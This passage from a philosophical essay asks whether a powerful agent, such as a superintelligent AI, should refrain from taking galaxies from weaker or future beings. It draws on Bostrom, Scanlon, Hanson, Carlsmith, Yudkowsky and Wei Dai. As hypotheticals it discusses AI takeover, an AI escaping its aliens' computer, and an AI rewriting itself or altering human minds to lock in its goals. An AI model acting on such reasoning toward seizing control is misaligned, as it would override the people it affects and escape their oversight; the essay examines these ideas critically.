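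If the argument succeeds, an agent should act on a compromise with agents it will never meet instead of imposing its own utility function, even in a region where nobody can resist. Compromising in this way isn't the same as acting morally. Oesterheld imagines a group of sadists who play the letter game for hours of torturing a slave instead of for dollars. By cooperating, they would get more hours of torture in total.

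### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, thinks there is probably already a "cosmic host" of beings much more powerful than us, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite. The host might consist of civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, the people running a simulation that we live in, or gods. Its members may have developed norms, as people do in clubs and countries. If so, he says, insisting that our own norms must prevail at any cost may be "objectionable and unwise".

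Imposing our own utility function on the universe would be unwise if the host could make us regret it. We might come within its reach later, or it might already control places we care about and treat them according to how it expects us to behave. This is the prudential half of the argument, and it applies to a paperclip maximizer as much as to anyone. But it puts us in B's position. If the host could overpower us without losing anything, we would have an excellent reason to obey it, but it would have no prudential reason to leave us anything. Bostrom suggests that the host's norms may let each civilization use some resources as it likes. He adds that we shouldn't insist on whichever division of influence seems fairest to us.

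The moral reasons to compromise don't depend on what the host can do to us. Bostrom imagines sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to keep it shut. He also suggests that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, or that if there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, the host would probably know them better than we do.

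Only a moral realist needs to worry about that last possibility. The train example should appeal to more people, but your fellow passengers have to breathe the air in the compartment, whereas a civilization in another part of the universe may never notice what we do with our galaxies. If it merely wishes that we would keep them dark, its wish, much like Korsgaard's wish for a statue of herself on campus, doesn't obviously give us a duty.

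In 2026 a critic set out the assumptions Bostrom's argument seems to need. Advanced civilizations would have to be rational in a sense we would recognize, coordinate over enormous distances, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. Those preferences would have to give us moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. The critic doubted all of this, and suggested that advanced civilizations might hide from one another, lie dormant until the universe gets colder, or take no interest in anyone else's affairs. The critic would also call a rule domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can easily enforce it. This objection damages the moral half of the argument more than the prudential half, since people under occupation often have good reason to obey an army even though they owe it nothing.

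The prudential half can still give us reason to defer even if we doubt its assumptions. If each of the five has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five have about a 17% chance of being true. Suppose we would lose everything by defying a real host, and 10% of our resources by deferring, whether or not the host is real. Defiance then leaves us with 83% of our resources on average and deference with 90%, so we should defer. If deferring took 20%, we should risk defiance.

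But we can't defer to norms until we know what they are. Bostrom suggests that we could keep resources in reserve until we hear from the host or our understanding comes closer to its own, though he warns that its norms may also cover what we do now. Waiting could therefore violate those norms, for example if the host wants a civilization to fill the galaxies it is leaving empty out of humility.

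## Restraint toward those who cannot resist

If an agent can take every galaxy without a damaging fight, it has no bargaining reason to leave its rivals anything. Contractualists think it may still owe them something. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person can have good grounds for rejecting a principle even if they are too weak to stop anyone from acting on it.

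Scanlon imagines neighbours negotiating over water rights in a county where one landowner already controls most of the water. The landowner doesn't need anybody's cooperation, and he gets angry when people question his position. Scanlon thinks the neighbours could reasonably insist that everyone is entitled to a minimum supply, and that the landowner would be unreasonable to refuse. But insisting might not be rational, since it could enrage him and leave them with less. Whether it would be rational for him to refuse depends on what he wants.

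John Rawls makes the same distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He describes reasonable people as willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others will. He observes that we can call a proposal perfectly rational, given someone's strong bargaining position, and still think it outrageous. An agent that seizes an inhabited galaxy because nobody can stop it may likewise be acting rationally but outrageously.

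Some philosophers have doubted that justice extends to people who can't fight back. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would require nothing of us. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls lists among the normal conditions for justice that nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. If people accept fair terms only because everyone gains by them, an agent that gains nothing has no reason to accept them. Scanlon avoids this problem by asking which principles people could reject if they were all looking for principles that others could accept too. Someone looking for such principles can't reject one on the ground that they are the strongest.

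Scanlon's test protects some people better than others. He holds that an objection to a principle must concern its effect on some individual, so it isn't enough to think that the world would be better without the act. The inhabitants of a galaxy can object that the agent is about to move their sun. A critic on Earth who finds dark galaxies beautiful has no similar objection to the settlement of an empty one. The critic might have a stronger objection to living at the mercy of an agent that answers to nobody, but that objection would concern the agent's power rather than its plans for the galaxies.

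But the agent may not care whether it can justify itself to anyone. The paperclip maximizer doesn't, and Scanlon's argument doesn't show that it is contradicting itself. Its conduct would still be unreasonable, and other people could take that into account when deciding whether to build, help or obey such an agent. Human beings who claim not to care are often bluffing, as tyrants tend to employ many people to explain why they deserve to rule.

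### Power over people who do not exist yet

People who don't exist yet cannot resist what we choose for them. The economist Robin Hanson complains that those who worry about AI want far too much control over the minds that will come after us. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs will be our descendants because we are passing on our habits of laughter, friendship, art and law to them. He says the worriers use "aligned" to mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". He compares them to someone who wants to ban leaving Earth because people in space will eventually outnumber those who stay.

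Hanson adds in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (2023) that the human future was never going to be aligned with us either. Cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our human descendants would then soon have values we find alien, perhaps within our lifetimes. If we wouldn't control them, he sees little reason to control AIs.

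The AI researcher Katja Grace has debated this with Hanson. According to Lantz's paraphrase in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Grace thought it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. She also asked whether human values had really changed that much. Hanson said they had, and mentioned gender, family, work and religion.

One of Hanson's arguments is that fighting your own descendants is an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants. This argument is no more persuasive than telling someone who uses contraception that natural selection disfavours it.

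Hanson has a better argument when he reminds us that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. But Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we carelessly created a civilization that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't control us. Perhaps Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily say this, because he denies that reasoning did much to change people's values. If the Greeks would have been horrified by us even with full understanding, their example gives us no reason to accept a future that would horrify us.

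Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. C. S. Lewis described a similar unease in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he imagined a generation of "conditioners" who can give their descendants any values they like. He compared a teacher who believes in an objective morality to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, because the teacher has to obey the same morality as the pupils. He thought the conditioners, who believe in no such morality, would be more like poultry-keepers.

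Carlsmith answers with a story. A boulder is rolling toward a button that would create Alice, who would want only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy. You haven't enslaved Bob. He can think for as long as he likes before he chooses what to do, and his values would have had causes even if nobody had planned him. You haven't brainwashed Alice either, because she never existed. If she already existed, breaking into her house at night to rewire her brain would be a different matter.

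The distinction between creating someone and altering them is less clear in practice. A young child has no settled values for a parent to respect, so a parent who teaches kindness is partly shaping the child and partly addressing someone who already exists. Carlsmith thinks the training of present-day AI systems raises more serious worries about brainwashing than the boulder does, since the trainers don't create a finished mind from scratch. Still, the boulder story shows that refusing to choose doesn't leave future people free, because if you let the boulder roll, the slope of the hill determines Alice's values.

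### An even deeper atheism

The more an agent would lose if its successors' values came out slightly wrong, the more tightly it would want to control them. Yudkowsky thinks it could lose nearly everything, because value is fragile. Besides the one wonderful experience repeated forever, he gives the example of a mind that feels it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. Another example is a civilization that makes real discoveries but has nobody conscious to enjoy them.

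The usual argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but if you stay on, the Red Line takes you to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. An agent that optimizes hard enough for one moral system always reaches the extremes, where that system diverges from the others.

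Carlsmith noticed that this argument doesn't mention machines. His essay on "an even deeper atheism" follows it to a bleak conclusion:

1. An agent that fully pursues slightly wrong values ruins the future.
2. Other people's values, once they have made them consistent, will differ at least slightly from mine.
3. So other people with unlimited power would ruin the future by my standards, much as a paperclip maximizer would.
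4. My own values will also change slightly.
5. So the only agent I can trust with unlimited power is myself, as I am now.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the conclusion, but he thinks people who believe in fragile values, intense optimization and moral anti-realism are under some pressure to accept it unless they add something to those beliefs.

The first step is too general. Grace points out that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet computers that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Whether a small error is disastrous depends on the kind of error. Suppose a galaxy's worth to us is 4 × *h* × *n*, where *h* is the share of its resources devoted to happiness and *n* is the share devoted to novelty. Splitting the resources equally gives the maximum worth of 1. The table shows what happens if we hand the galaxy to agents with slightly different goals.

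| What the agent maximizes | Share for happiness | Share for novelty | Worth to us |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* × *n* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *h*^0.6 × *n*^0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| *h*^0.9 × *n*^0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| *h* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We lose only 4% of the galaxy's value if an agent gives happiness somewhat too much weight, but all of it if the agent leaves out novelty. The example understates the risk because it offers the agents only two ways to use a galaxy. A real agent would search through arrangements of matter that nobody thought of when writing down its goal, and "happiness" might cover something we would find worthless.

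Humans plausibly make the more serious kind of error by one another's standards. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with perfect experiences inside a machine, or with one perfect experience repeated. Those friends would waste the universe by Yudkowsky's standards. Even people who all want to maximize pleasure might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure and regard one another's as worthless. Much of what people want is also for themselves and their families, so two thoroughly selfish people are badly aligned with each other no matter how alike they are.

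One reply is that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. Another reply is that a very powerful human would soon satisfy their selfish wants, much as Wei Dai suspected. That seems plausible, but Carlsmith asks why we couldn't then give an AI wants that are just as easily satisfied.

The fourth step is hard to deny, since a book, a love affair or indigestion might change someone's values a little. Yudkowsky's account of "right" allows for changes that result from good arguments, but not for changes caused by something like indigestion. If a change that small could ruin the future, an agent with unlimited power would have to use it immediately, before its own values changed.

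So although the argument gives the critic good reason to fear the agent, it gives the agent no reason for restraint. If an agent already controls everything and believes that any other values would waste the galaxies, it should act at once and prevent anyone else from gaining control.

Carlsmith thinks the trouble comes from imagining anybody as dictator of the universe. People have never shared a utility function, and they manage to live together partly because laws, rivals and divided powers keep any of them from having unlimited power. A reader of his essay added that if strangers with different values were bad for us just because they reduced our share of power, population growth would be bad for us too. But the reader doubted that anyone would be better off, even by selfish standards, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

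The reader is probably right about population, but strangers benefit us largely because we can trade with them and none of them rules alone. Hanson is also thinking of a world with many agents. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he put the chance that a single AI would suddenly take over at much less than one percent. If an agent does end up with no rivals, there is no balance of power to restrain it. Carlsmith also warns that a balance of power isn't enough, since a universe divided between staple-maximizers and thumbtack-maximizers would have no dictator but very little else good about it.

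### Being nicer than a paperclip maximizer

An agent may also hold back because it wants to. Yudkowsky asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer belonging to very slow aliens whose society had something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter all the aliens to escape.

Carlsmith thinks being nice in this sense means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. The aliens don't want to die, and that in itself is a reason not to kill them. A preference for better uses of matter isn't enough, because a sufficiently powerful classical utilitarian would have a reason to turn existing people into something that produced pleasure more efficiently, just as a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to turn them into paperclips.

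A nice agent also respects boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. Then he supposes that the sect grows rich by honest work and becomes the most powerful group on Earth. Its members never hurt anyone or take anyone's property, and they leave everyone else plenty of room to live as they like, but they turn most of the galaxies into paperclips.

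Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it resembles murder, because the distant galaxies weren't ours and the sect won them in something like a race to settle empty land. He therefore distinguishes between defending yourself against an invader, competing with someone who has different tastes, and invading someone else to get what you want. If Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who made only paperclips, and nobody there was suffering, Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave them alone, however much he preferred fun to paperclips.

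If he is right, the agent in the opening case can restrain itself without acting against its values. It may want full galaxies and also want not to be the sort of agent that takes them from their inhabitants. The defence that it is only acting on its values would then justify leaving some galaxies alone.

A large enough prize can still outweigh a fixed dislike of conquest, so the agent would need boundaries it won't cross for any gain if it is to hold back at every scale. But few people want boundaries with no exceptions. Carlsmith, for example, wouldn't let anyone torture children or conscious computer programs in their own backyard. He also leaves open when something becomes somebody's property, and whether we could tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. The agent has to answer such questions before it can know which galaxies it must leave alone.

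### A wish that other minds may not share

This kind of niceness is itself a particular value. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having fun in ways he could barely understand. He likes vanilla ice cream, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy. That wish is much broader than his taste for vanilla, but other minds may still lack it. For example, we may hope that an alien ant queen gets what she wants, even though she may not hope the same for us.

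Soares was answering people who ask why AI should have human values instead of some others. He suspects that many of them are relying on a love of diversity, which they assume any intelligent mind would share. If so, they are asking for one of their own values without realizing it. The same is true of a critic who wants the agent to be tolerant. Tolerance may well be the best thing the critic could ask for, but an agent that doesn't already care about it wouldn't be irrational to refuse.

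Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that it might take very little kindness to spare the weak. He noted that humans care slightly about what other creatures want, even powerless ones, and saw no good reason to be confident that AIs would care nothing. If an agent controlled a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, and cared just enough to give up a trillionth of the stars, everybody else would have a hundred million.

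Soares doubted that human kindness takes this form. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could instead spend it on fish that eventually learned the meaning of friendship. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try to help in another way if they saw that someone hated their help. Another participant liked chickens and wished them well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it.

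If you couldn't resist an agent, you would be safe only if it cared about you in particular and about what you want for yourself. An agent that sincerely wished you well could still turn you into something it considers better, as Pearce's superintelligence might. An agent that cared about happy creatures in general could replace you with some. Wei Dai raised a worse possibility, that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of the human tendency to enjoy power over others or an enemy's suffering.

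### Acting on everyone's preferences

An agent that dislikes imposing its own values might try to have none and carry out a compromise between everyone else's. This is roughly preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's equally. Carlsmith sees why this appeals to people who have given up on objective morality, since they would no longer be imposing their own arbitrary will. But the agent has to make several choices before it can carry out the compromise.

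An AI that acts on others' preferences first has to decide whose preferences count. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a sufficiently advanced AI should do what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where their wishes would then agree. He wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness and partly because the programmers shouldn't be jerks. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would apply to conscious AIs if we already shared the world with them. If we excluded them because their values differed from ours, we would have a reason to exclude many humans too, and the programmers might end up consulting only themselves. But if every agent gets an equal say, a paperclip maximizer could make a billion copies of itself and outvote us.

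The agent also needs a common scale for comparing utilities, since utility functions don't include one. It might rescale everyone's utilities so that their best possible outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0. A creature that cared only about the colour of street lamps would then count as losing as much from the wrong lamps as a human would from the worst possible torture. Other scales avoid this result, but the agent would have to show that its scale was fair, and it can't do that by adding up preferences it doesn't yet know how to compare.

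Some people want to dominate others. Suppose a million spectators would each gain 0.001 from watching a man being tortured, and he would lose 500. Together they would gain 1,000, so the compromise is to torture him. The economist John Harsanyi, who defended preference utilitarianism, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. That rule would save the man, but it is a moral judgment about which preferences deserve respect, and Harsanyi could not have derived it from the spectators' preferences. Without some such judgment, a crowd of sadists is the same problem for the compromise as the fanatic was for Hare.

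It may also be easier to change preferences than to satisfy them. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010), Wei Dai considers an AI that ranks each possible history of the world by adding up the utilities that everyone who ever lives in it would assign to it. Suppose ten people each score the world at 60 out of 100. With a great deal of work, the AI could raise every score to 80, for a total of 800. It could instead alter the people's minds until they all scored the world at 100, for a total of 1,000. Or it could kill them and create a thousand people who are delighted with everything, for a total of 100,000.

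The AI could avoid this by counting only the people who exist when it makes the decision. The ten people presumably don't want it to kill them or tamper with their minds, so those plans score badly by their present preferences. But people are born and die, and the AI can foresee that it will later serve people with other preferences, who may undo its work. That would be a loss by its current standard, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to serve the original ten forever. Everyone who lived afterwards would be subject to the wishes of the people who happened to be alive when it made the decision, much as Lewis feared.

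One commenter wasn't troubled by this, since many people alive today care about future generations and would want the AI to look after them. Another thought only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself. We could perhaps build one whose goal provided for changes in whom it serves. But we would then have decided that later people should be able to overrule earlier ones, some of whom would object.

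Wei Dai mentions Hanson's more inclusive approach, which considers the dead, the unborn and people who might have existed. But if the AI counts all possible people equally, opposite utility functions cancel out, so it has to give some people more weight than others. It can't set those weights by asking everyone, because it would first have to decide whose answers count.

An agent that adopts a rule like this still imposes it on those who don't accept it. The sadists didn't agree to Harsanyi's exclusions, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't agree to any rule that left it with fewer paperclips than it could get by force. Carlsmith admits this about his own liberalism, which he doesn't claim is a neutral arbiter.

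The agent still has reason not to take everything, because Scanlon's test depends on how strong each person's objection would be. If the agent seizes every galaxy, the inhabitants can object that it has taken their homes and left them no say in their future. If it leaves inhabited galaxies alone and shares out the empty ones, the critic can keep some of them empty and can object only that strangers are living happily in the others. The agent can answer that objection fairly well, but it would need a better answer for a negative utilitarian, who objects to the suffering in those other galaxies and wouldn't be consoled by owning some empty ones.
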